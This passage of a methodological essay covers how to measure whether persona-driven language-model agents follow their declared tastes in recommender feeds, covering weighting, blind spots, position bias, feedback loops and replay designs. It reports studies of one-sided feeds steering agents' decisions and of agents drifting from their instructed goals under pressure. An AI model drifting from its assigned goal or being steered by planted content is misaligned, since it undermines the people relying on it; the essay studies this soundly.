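Calculating separate rates for cooking and gossip corrects for the balance between topics, but not for which cooking clips the recommender picks. Suppose the cooking-heavy feed contains 72 dumpling clips and eight baking clips, and the agent watches 63 of the dumpling clips and one of the baking clips. Its rate for cooking is 64 out of 80, or 80%. But if the catalogue has as many baking clips as dumpling clips, the agent's rate across all the cooking clips in the catalogue is 50%, the average of 87.5% for dumplings and 12.5% for baking.

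A random draw from the catalogue avoids this because the recommender doesn't influence the choice. It can also work inside an ordinary feed, as *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed with human users of the video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, each time the recommender produced a list of videos for one of the chosen users, there was a fixed probability that software would replace a randomly chosen video in the list with one from a pool of 7,583. Every video in the pool was equally likely to be drawn, and the users weren't aware of the change.

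The published data cover 27,285 users and 1,186,059 random exposures, with 12 kinds of feedback such as likes and viewing time. Some earlier datasets contain millions of clicks on randomly chosen items but don't identify the users. Others came from asking people to rate random items, and those ratings may not reflect how people behave when browsing. In one, 5,400 users of a Yahoo service each rated ten random songs.

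This design shows each user few random videos. Kuaishou users saw an average of only 43 each, which is plenty for studying the whole group but very few for studying one person's tastes. An agent would also see few. If one exposure in ten is random and the catalogue is half cooking and half gossip, a run of 1,000 clips provides about 50 random clips on each topic. An 80% cooking rate would then have a margin of error of about 11 points. Repeating the run would reduce that margin, and this is much easier with an agent than with a person.

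For commercial reasons, Gao and colleagues did not disclose how often the software inserted random videos into the feed. Outsiders can still analyse the random exposures separately, but they can't calculate how likely any given slot was to receive one. In a simulated feed, the researcher sets this probability and can publish it.

### Weighting by the chance of being shown

A researcher who already has a log from an uneven feed can correct for the imbalance with inverse propensity weighting, which weights each watched clip in inverse proportion to its probability of being shown. In the cooking-heavy feed, each clip shown has a 0.8 probability of being cooking and a 0.2 probability of being gossip. If the catalogue has equal numbers of each, a watched cooking clip gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and a watched gossip clip gets 1 / 0.2 = 5. In the gossip-heavy feed, the weights are swapped.

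| | Cooking-heavy feed | Gossip-heavy feed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking agent: cooking clips | 64 × 1.25 = 80 | 16 × 5 = 80 |
| Cooking agent: gossip clips | 4 × 5 = 20 | 16 × 1.25 = 20 |
| **Cooking agent: weighted share** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Random agent: cooking clips | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Random agent: gossip clips | 10 × 5 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |
| **Random agent: weighted share** | **50%** | **50%** |

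The cooking agent now scores 80% in both feeds and the random agent 50%, as they would in an evenly mixed feed. With only two topics, weighting and separate rates correct for the mix equally well, but weighting can also use a different probability for every clip. In the dumpling and baking example, it would give each watched baking clip nine times the weight of a watched dumpling clip, which would recover the 50% rate for the whole catalogue.

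The method is much older than recommenders. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied it to recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* by comparing recommendations to medical treatments. Doctors don't give out drugs at random, so simply comparing patients who took a drug with those who didn't can mislead. Film ratings can mislead for the same reason, because recommenders don't show films at random and people mostly rate films they expected to like.

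Schnabel and colleagues tested the correction on a partly artificial dataset in which they knew how all 944 users would rate all 1,683 films. They revealed 5% of the ratings and made a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four- or five-star one. They compared two sets of predictions that had the same number of mistakes. The first set predicted five stars for some films that users would rate one star, while the second predicted five stars for some that users would rate four, so its mistakes were much smaller.

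| Average error, in stars | True value | Revealed ratings, unweighted | Revealed ratings, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted figures rank the predictions in the wrong order because the worst mistakes are about films whose ratings almost never appear. An agent test can go wrong in the same way if the recommender rarely shows the clips the agent handles badly.

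Chance can also make the mix of clips shown differ from the feed's probabilities. Suppose the cooking-heavy feed shows 85 cooking clips instead of the expected 80, and the agent watches 68 of them. Multiplying 68 by 1.25 and dividing by 100 exposures gives a cooking rate of 85%, five points too high. A variant of the method divides by the total weight of the cooking clips shown, 85 × 1.25, and gives the correct 80%. Schnabel and colleagues note that this variant is often more stable but has a small bias.

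The researcher needs to know the probabilities. A simulator can log them, but on a live platform the researcher has to estimate them. In tests by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting with poor estimates was never worse than not weighting. However, those estimates started from a small sample of randomly revealed ratings, which an outsider auditing a real platform usually doesn't have.

### Topics that rarely or never appear

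Weighting can't correct for a topic the agent never saw. If a feed contains only cooking clips, every clip an agent watches is about cooking, so an agent that prefers cooking and one that picks at random both score 100%. Weighting can't separate their scores because there are no gossip clips to weight.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls such gaps in a log "blind spots" and shows how large the resulting error is. Suppose the researcher uses the cooking-only log to estimate how often the agent would take the correct action in a feed split evenly between cooking and gossip. If the agent is correct on 80% of the items in each half, each half contributes 40 points and the true answer is 80%. Because the log has no gossip, the estimate is 40%. In general, the estimate falls short by whatever the missing items would have contributed. A longer log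 makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

Sachdeva and colleagues describe three ways to handle missing data that can be adapted to a feed test. The researcher can limit the claim to what the feed showed, and report only that the agent watches 80% of cooking clips. The researcher can also estimate the missing behaviour from similar items, such as clips about celebrity chefs, but the result is only as accurate as that estimate. The third option is to restrict the estimate to feeds that contain very little of the missing topic. If a feed is 5% gossip, the agent's treatment of gossip can change the share of correct actions by at most five percentage points.

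Sachdeva and colleagues got particularly good results from the last approach, but they were choosing between recommendation algorithms and could avoid those with large blind spots. A researcher testing whether an agent avoids gossip can't leave gossip out of the feed.

Very small amounts of gossip cause a different problem. If the feed has 98 cooking clips and two gossip clips, each watched gossip clip gets a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50. The table shows how the weighted score depends on what the cooking agent does with those two clips, assuming it watches its usual 80% of the cooking clips, which contribute a total weight of 80.

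| Gossip clips watched | Chance of this happening | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 100% |
| One | 32% | 62% |
| Two | 4% | 44% |

None of the possible scores is close to the correct 80%, and a single clip can change the result by 38 points. Capping the largest weights would make the score more stable, but it would bring back some of the bias that weighting was meant to remove. A better solution is to show a larger share of gossip clips, because at two in every hundred, the agent would need to see 5,000 clips to see 100 about gossip.

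### The order of the clips

A recommender sets the order of the clips as well as the mix, and usually puts the best matches first. An agent that picks whatever is at the top will therefore seem to follow its persona. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) warns that high scores in simulations may reflect this habit of picking by position instead of real interest.

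Showing the items in random order exposes position bias, the tendency to choose items by their place in the list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) used this check on a list of 48 titles and found little position bias in most models and more in people. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended hotels in second to fifth place 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less often than hotels in first place, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of first place was about 26 points. Researchers therefore have to run the check on the model they are testing.

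*Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that agents tended to overvalue the items at the top of a list, but did so less when the prompt explained that the order was random, so including this explanation may help.

### Whether the mix changes the agent

The calculations so far assume that the agent's rates are the same in every feed, which may be wrong if what it reads changes how it behaves later. The most direct evidence comes from a preprint, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026), which tests the mix of posts and their order separately.

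In Usman's feed experiments, a model plays an undecided professional in their thirties and reads short posts about office and remote work, five at a time. It likes, shares or skips each post and gives a reason. It then chooses an office-centred, hybrid or remote-centred policy. Usman compares the choices after a pro-office feed with those after a pro-remote feed. A difference of −1 means the feeds moved the average choice one full option in the direction they favoured, and 0 means they had no effect.

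For Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the selection of posts mattered much more than their order. When the two feeds contained different selections of posts, the difference was −0.68. Usman had matched the posts on features such as length, strength of opinion and intensity of language, so these are unlikely to explain it. When the feeds contained the same 50 posts in different orders, the difference was −0.06, too small to distinguish from no effect.

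Google's Gemma 4-e4b chose the hybrid option in all 300 trials, and also when it had read no posts. The posts may still have influenced it, because a choice between three options can't show a small change of opinion.

An earlier version of the preprint, *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026), changed the selection and the order of the posts together, so it could not separate their effects. It reported that one-sided feeds could shift a model's choices when it was undecided, in the clearest cases from 5% to 100%, but could not overturn a choice that the model already favoured. The revised version no longer treats the second finding as confirmed.

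The revised version also tests seven other open models. The average effect of a one-sided feed ranged from −0.09 for GLM-4.7 to −0.83 for OLMo 3. Three versions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which read the same kind of material as a set of documents, showed no significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Usman cautions that this doesn't prove the material has no effect on them.

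Compared with reading nothing, reading a balanced set of documents still moved the open models' choices by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 of an option. An even mix of cooking and gossip may therefore still affect the agent. Usman also warned the models that an untrusted system had selected the documents and might have over-represented one side, but this reduced the effect by only 0.025 on average. A warning about order may work better, because a model can ignore an item's position but can't take into account documents it has never seen.

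This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the cooking agent. Usman measured a decision made after browsing, not the likes and skips during it. The persona was undecided, whereas the cooking agent has explicit tastes that might make it harder to influence. All the posts were about one topic and were written by a language model, and nobody independently checked that the posts on each side were equally persuasive.

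To test for the same effect, a researcher could give one copy of the cooking agent the cooking-heavy feed and another the gossip-heavy feed, then show both the same randomly chosen clips in the same order. Both copies would need to remember what they had seen. If they accepted the shared clips at about the same rates, the earlier feeds would have changed only the score. If the copy from the gossip-heavy feed watched 35% of gossip clips while the other still watched 20%, the feed would have changed the agent's behaviour, and the researcher could not use any weighting of the original logs to work out what the agent would have done without that feed.

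## What happens when the recommender learns from the agent

In the cooking-heavy and gossip-heavy feeds of the previous section, the agent's choices did not affect which clips came next. A learning recommender uses each like to choose later clips, so a chance event early in a run can affect everything after it.

### From one like to an apparent taste

Suppose a simple recommender starts with one point for cooking and one for gossip, and shows each topic with a probability equal to its share of the points. Every like adds a point to the liked clip's topic. The agent has no preference and likes half of all clips at random.

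By chance, the first clip is about dumplings and the agent likes it. Cooking now has two of the three points, so the chance that the next clip is about cooking rises from 50% to 67%. That gives the agent more opportunities to like cooking clips than gossip clips. If it next likes another cooking clip, the chance rises to 75%.

This is a version of Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. After ten likes, every split between the two topics is equally likely, including ten for cooking and none for gossip. At least eight of the ten likes go to cooking in 27% of runs, compared with about 5% if the feed stays evenly mixed. A researcher who counted the likes in one of those runs would see what looks like a strong preference for cooking, even though the agent has no preferences.

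Separate acceptance rates for each topic would expose this agent, because it likes 50% of the clips on each. With a real recommender, the rates are less reliable. It may learn which cooking clips the agent tends to accept, which raises the cooking rate, and it may show too few gossip clips to estimate the gossip rate well. Weighting by exposure can't correct for clips the agent never saw. If the agent remembers what it has seen, a one-sided feed may also change how it behaves.

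### Fixed preferences and changing behaviour

According to *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a tool for simulating recommenders, algorithmic confounding occurs when a recommender learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt gave an early and influential account of this problem in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017).

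Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences never changed. The users were simple formulas, not language models. At each step, a user chose the item with the highest score. An item's score was its expected appeal multiplied by *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is its position in the list, so an item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the item in first place to outscore it.

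The researchers paired each user with the user the recommender rated most similar and measured how much their choices overlapped. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender, which ranks items by users' true preferences. When a recommender learned from the data only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to that level. When it learned again after every step, their choices kept becoming more similar without making them better off. This happened with every recommender tested except the random one. The users' preferences were fixed, so the recommenders must have caused the change in behaviour.

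Whether the loop makes users too similar depends on the measure. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and changed one line of code to pair users by their true preferences instead of the recommender's estimates. Two of the recommenders then made users less similar than the ideal one did. This weakens the conclusion about similarity, but different recommenders can still lead users with the same preferences to behave differently.

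Winecoff and colleagues also discuss a simulation in which a user's liking for an item grows with every interaction, so the narrowing of interests comes from the users. Both kinds of simulation can produce a log in which a user sees and chooses a shrinking range of items, so a researcher can't tell from the log alone whether the user's tastes have changed.

### How quickly TikTok responds

A real platform's recommender can adapt to an agent quickly, as audits of TikTok show. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, a language model judged from each video's description and hashtags whether it matched a bot's interest, and if it did, a script rewatched the video, liked it and followed its creator. TikTok began to favour the bot's interest after an average of about 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for bots interested in both, with most of these shifts coming within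 the first 200 videos. Over whole runs, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming bots, 52% for food bots and 67% for bots with both interests.

The bots with two interests are the most useful for an agent test. Their script treated gaming and food the same way, but in a statistical model of their feeds, the long-run shares were 49% gaming and 18% food. A researcher who counted likes would wrongly conclude that these bots preferred gaming by nearly three to one. The difference might come from TikTok's recommender, from the supply of videos, or from the language model, which may have recognised gaming more easily.

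In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University tested whether users can undo this personalisation. They studied cooking, fitness and sports betting in TikTok's mobile app, with five runs per topic. To establish an interest in cooking, an account watched 25 cooking videos from the search results, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of the 200, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

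In a preliminary test, the researchers made copies of a cooking account and had them behave differently for the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it and 16% for copies that skipped it. For copies that marked each cooking video as "Not Interested", the share fell to 4.75%, which was not reliably different from the share for an account with no interests.

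In the main experiment, some accounts expressed disinterest in a topic for 200 videos and then started watching videos on it again. Kaplan and colleagues recorded a relapse if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept expressing disinterest.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
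| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

This shows that renewed watching can outweigh 200 videos of disinterest, especially if the user only skipped. It doesn't show how long the signals of disinterest would last for a user who did nothing further, because the accounts watched the topic again. With five runs per topic, the differences between topics are also uncertain.

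If the cooking agent skips gossip for 200 clips and then opens a few gossip clips by mistake, a platform that behaves like this may send it many more of them. The log would then show the agent spending more of its time on gossip, which could look like a change of taste even if the agent made mistakes at the same rate as before.

### Starting conditions and feedback weights

A researcher who builds the recommender has to decide what it shows first and how much it learns from each action. Sukiennik and colleagues tested both decisions in SimTok. They measured variety by entropy, which is higher when an agent's videos are spread more evenly over more categories. They measured satisfaction as the share of watched videos that got a positive reaction.

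One SimTok experiment varied the share of first-round videos that matched the agent's declared interests, from none to all. Feeds that began with only matching videos had the most variety by the end, but lower satisfaction. Feeds that began with 0% or 25% matching videos also gained variety, and satisfaction stayed high. SimTok concludes that a lower starting match leads to more variety, but the feeds with the highest starting match ended with the most. The relationship may be more complicated, or 20 agents may be too few to reveal it.

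Another experiment varied the weights the recommender gave to each reaction. The progressive weights, which also penalised skips, produced more variety and higher satisfaction than the default. Reversed weights, which counted plain watching twice as much as a like, comment or save, produced the highest satisfaction and the least variety. When the recommender recorded only whether the agent had watched or skipped, satisfaction was very low in most rounds.

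Satisfaction in SimTok, which is similar to an acceptance rate, changed when the researchers altered only the recommender. Two studies could therefore use the same agents and personas but report different adherence because they chose different recommender weights.

### George and Sofia

The SocialAgents experiment by Stavrou and Gkikizas shows how hard it is to interpret an apparent change of taste on a live platform. George, the financial analyst, followed investing, personal finance, fitness and business leadership. Sofia, a 25-year-old social media coordinator, followed fashion, travel and fitness. In the first session, about 60% to 80% of the posts the platform showed them matched their declared interests. This figure doesn't measure how closely the agents followed those interests, because it includes posts they ignored.

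The rest of George's feed included mental health clips, motivational posts and street food. Stavrou and Gkikizas report that he engaged with psychology and food about as often as with finance. Sofia began engaging with gadgets and stories about entrepreneurs. By the fifth session, these topics appeared regularly in both feeds. Stavrou and Gkikizas conclude that the algorithm had expanded the agents' tastes.

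The same log could come from agents that changed or from agents that stayed the same. George's persona might always have accepted street food but not seen any until the platform tried showing it. If the software gave the model the same persona for every post and no memory of earlier ones, this must be what happened, apart from chance, because nothing in the prompt had changed. The persona's wording, the model's default preferences and the delay the platform recorded as watch time could all have helped the new topics spread.

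A simple check would have been to show street food posts to a copy of George that had never used the platform. If the copy accepted them as often as George did in the fifth session, the platform had found an existing interest rather than created one. Each persona was also run only once, so it is unclear whether a second George would have ended up with street food or something else.

Stavrou and Gkikizas then added the new topics to the personas' declared interests. George gained five, including recipes, concerts and travel vlogs. Sofia gained nine, including personal finance, geopolitical conflict and workout tutorials, although workout routines were among her original interests. When the researchers reran the simulation, both feeds broadened further. George received and engaged with bodybuilding posts, gadget reviews and podcast highlights.

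Rewriting a persona in this way makes any later adherence score circular. Suppose the cooking agent likes 30 of the 50 cooking clips and 15 of the 50 travel clips it sees. Its persona mentions cooking but not travel, so 30 of its 45 likes, or 67%, match a declared interest. If the researcher adds travel to the persona, the score rises to 100% without any change in the agent's behaviour. An agent that liked clips at random would also reach 100% after enough rewriting.

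A new run with the rewritten persona doesn't solve the problem. The prompt now tells the agent that it likes travel, so its likes for travel clips show that it can follow the new prompt, not that it developed the taste by browsing.

Yang and colleagues also update their simulated shoppers' profiles, but they keep the original. Every few rounds, the model summarises all the shopper's choices and uses the summary to write a new profile, anchored to the original. This should limit how far a shopper can move from its starting point, and it gives researchers something fixed to score against. But the new profile still goes into the prompt for later choices, so the method has the same circularity. In an agent test, the safest approach is to score every run against the original persona and report any new interests separately.

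### When the agent itself changes

Agents can also drift from their instructions when no recommender is learning from them. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had models manage a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no direct instruction to change course.

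Each model also did a baseline run without this pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the share under pressure, then

goal drift = φ_b − φ_e,

with negative values counted as zero. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

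All four models drifted somewhat, and how much they drifted depended heavily on the model and the prompt. When the prompt simply gave profit as the goal and the messages favoured lower emissions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how much current models drift.

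The method is more relevant to feeds than the numerical results are. Agents with the same random seed received messages of equal frequency and strength, so differences between them came mostly from the agents themselves. One part of the environment did respond to the agents' behavior. After an agent strayed from its goal, it received news praising its strategy.

Arike and colleagues found evidence that models became more likely to continue existing patterns as their prompts grew longer. A cooking agent with a long memory might therefore skip a good recipe because its last 50 actions were skips. A feed full of gossip would create this kind of memory in an agent that follows its persona well.

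The model may also start to play a different person. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that simulated users with identical personas can differ between experimental conditions. A persona leaves most facts about a user open, and the model fills them in from the rest of the prompt, including the treatment under test. In the paper's example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may infer that the man is a serious athlete. If the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. Any difference in satisfaction could then come from differences between the simulated men rather than between the coaches.

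To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about traits that the treatment could not change in a real person, such as race. They measure the total variation distance between the answers in the two conditions:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer in condition 1) − P(answer in condition 2)|.

Suppose 60% of the cooking agents say they grew up in a city after a cooking-heavy feed, and 45% say so after a gossip-heavy one. The distance between the two sets of answers is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Chance alone will usually produce a distance above zero, so the researcher should compare 0.15 with the distance between two groups that saw the same feed.

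Lin and colleagues found such shifts in several major model families. They reduced the shifts by adding more facts to the persona, which they drew from the answers in both conditions and then held the same in each. Facts relevant to both the treatment and the outcome worked best, while less relevant ones sometimes made the problem worse.

### Frozen and replayed feeds

The simplest way to tell whether the agent or the feed has changed is to freeze the feed, so that every agent sees the same clips in the same order whatever it does. If the cooking agent accepts 5% of gossip clips at the start of a long run and 20% at the end, the recommender can't have caused the increase. The later clips might still be more tempting, so the researcher should swap the early and late clips in half the runs. Repeating the test without the agent's memory would show whether earlier clips caused the change, because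 the prompt for each clip would then be the same wherever it appeared.

A frozen feed doesn't change in response to what the agent opens, so a test that uses one can measure how often the agent makes mistakes but not how those mistakes affect later recommendations. An agent that wrongly opens one gossip clip in 20 would do well on this test, but on a live platform those few mistakes might lead the recommender to show it a lot more gossip.

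In a replay, the researcher records the feed that a learning recommender gives one agent, then shows the recording to another agent. Suppose the cooking agent gives 90% of its likes to cooking, and the researcher replays its feed to a copy of the model without a persona. If the copy also gives 90% of its likes to cooking, the original agent's likes are no evidence that it was following its persona. If the copy gives cooking only 60%, the persona changed how the agent treated those clips.

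However, the recording is tailored to the agent that produced it and may contain very little gossip for the copy to accept or refuse. The copy's actions also don't change the feed, so the replay can't show what feed those actions would have produced.

Kaplan and colleagues found a way to copy a TikTok account's history, although researchers can't make TikTok replay a feed. Their software recorded what one account had watched and skipped, then sent TikTok the same record from new accounts. In a check, four copies of a cooking account were due to receive about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three blank accounts were. Researchers can then have the copies behave differently and see how their feeds diverge. Even copies that behave identically get different feeds, because TikTok's choices are partly random. The team also had to reverse-engineer parts of the app, so an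 update could break the method.

### Crossing persona and history

A frozen feed can show that an agent has changed, and a replay can show how much of a result the feed could produce. To measure the effects of persona and history together, the researcher can pair each persona with each history. This extends the earlier test in which two copies of the cooking agent see different feeds and then the same clips.

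The researcher lets an agent that likes cooking and dislikes gossip use a learning recommender, and records its feed. The researcher then does the same with an agent that has the opposite tastes. Each persona goes through each recording, which makes four combinations of persona and feed. Finally, all four agents see the same randomly chosen test clips with the recommender switched off.

The agents should remember the recorded clips and their own reactions, but not the reactions of the agent that produced the recording. Otherwise, the cooking agent's memory might include likes it never gave to gossip clips, and the test would partly measure whether it imitates those likes.

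The results in the table are invented. Each number is the percentage of cooking test clips accepted minus the percentage of gossip test clips accepted, so a positive number means cooking clips were accepted at a higher rate.

| Cooking persona, cooking history (a) | Cooking persona, gossip history (b) | Gossip persona, cooking history (c) | Gossip persona, gossip history (d) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
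| 50 | 50 | −50 | −50 | The agent follows its persona, and the feed only changed what it saw |
| 50 | −50 | 50 | −50 | The agent follows its history and ignores its persona |
| 50 | 20 | −20 | −50 | Persona and history both matter |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | −50 | History changes the gossip persona but not the cooking persona |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | The model favours cooking whatever its persona or history |

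The average effects are

effect of the persona = (a + b − c − d) / 4,

effect of the history = (a − b + c − d) / 4.

In the third row, where persona and history both matter, the average effect is 35 points for the persona and 15 for the history. The fourth row has the same averages, but its history has no effect on the cooking persona. Researchers should therefore report all four results, not just the averages.

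For each agent, Stavrou and Gkikizas observed only two of the four combinations of persona and feed. For George, these were his original persona with the feed it produced and his expanded persona with the feed that followed. Because the persona and the feed changed together, the results can't show how much each contributed.

A crossed test needs more runs than the other designs. Two runs by the same agent can end in very different feeds, as the ten likes in the urn example show, so one recording for each persona isn't enough. Some combinations are also artificial, because an agent that follows its cooking persona would rarely produce a feed full of gossip. The test measures how such a history would affect the agent, but not how likely the agent is to end up with one.

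### Contrasting agents on one recommender

It also helps to find out how much the feed depends on the agent. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the same simulated users two contrasting prompts. In one run, they instructed the users to seek out items that did not match their tastes. In the other, they instructed them to rely on the recommender and start with a few of the top-ranked items. The experiments used 200 agents, and the recommender learned from their choices over eight rounds.

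The measure, called Bubble Escape Potential (BEP), compares how many categories appeared in the recommendations. If *D*ₜ is the total over all users in round *t* when they explore, and *D*′ₜ is the total when they rely on the recommender, then

BEP = (1/T) × Σ (*D*ₜ / *D*′ₜ),

where *T* is the number of rounds. If exploring users see an average of 12 categories and the others see eight, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio near 1 means that the users' behaviour made little difference, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a severe filter bubble. In one of their comparisons, a change in the users' behaviour affected variety more than a change of recommender did.

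A ratio near 1 can also have a harmless cause. A recommender that picks items at random does not use behaviour, so both groups should see about the same variety and the ratio should be close to 1. Adding some random items to an ordinary recommender could also lower the ratio. If both groups saw two more categories, it would fall from 12/8 = 1.5 to 14/10 = 1.4, even though everyone's feed was more varied. This may partly explain why Feng and colleagues found that mild randomness did not help users escape.

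A researcher testing an agent could use this contrast by running the cooking agent beside a copy that accepts whatever is at the top of the list. If both end up with the same feed, the feed isn't evidence of the cooking agent's taste. But this design can't test whether the agent chooses for itself, because the prompts specify how it should behave. Feng and colleagues also gave the exploring users the highest levels of activity and diversity and the others the lowest, so the ratio can't show which difference mattered.

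### One persona behind different accounts

On a live platform, researchers can't freeze the recommender, but they can keep the agent's instructions fixed, as Morosini and colleagues did in their audit of X. They randomly assigned each persona's accounts to a baseline or to one of three conditions that changed the account's apparent age, gender or location. Two accounts could then appear to belong to a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old while their agents behaved alike.

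For a persona *π* and two versions of the visible attribute, *s*₁ and *s*₀, they estimated

Δ_π = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*],

where *Y* is a property of the feed, such as the share of political posts, and E means the average over many possible runs. The agent had no memory of earlier posts that could change its behaviour over time. This also gave some protection against the shifts in simulated users that Lin and colleagues describe.

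Changing a visible attribute had little effect on average, but the effects varied between personas and sometimes went in opposite directions. Individual personas showed roughly twice as many significant effects as chance would produce. This is evidence that X responds to these attributes, but many of the individual results could still be due to chance. The audit found clearer differences between the political groups. X's algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning posts for left-leaning and right-leaning users, and suppressed left-leaning posts for right-leaning users.

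The estimate includes everything that follows from the changed attribute. If X initially shows slightly more political posts to an older-looking account, the agent has more of them to like, and its likes may lead X to show still more. The audit can't separate X's first response from this later increase. That matters little to an auditor who wants the total effect, and random assignment makes the estimate of that effect credible.

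The audit cannot test whether the agents followed their personas, because it compares accounts that share one. To test that on a live platform, the researcher would have to keep the visible attributes the same and vary the persona. Differences between the feeds would then show that the personas led to different behaviour, but not how much the behaviour differed, because the platform could amplify a small difference. To measure the difference directly, the researcher could take a copy of each agent off the platform at regular intervals, with its memory intact, and give all the copies the same fixed set of clips.
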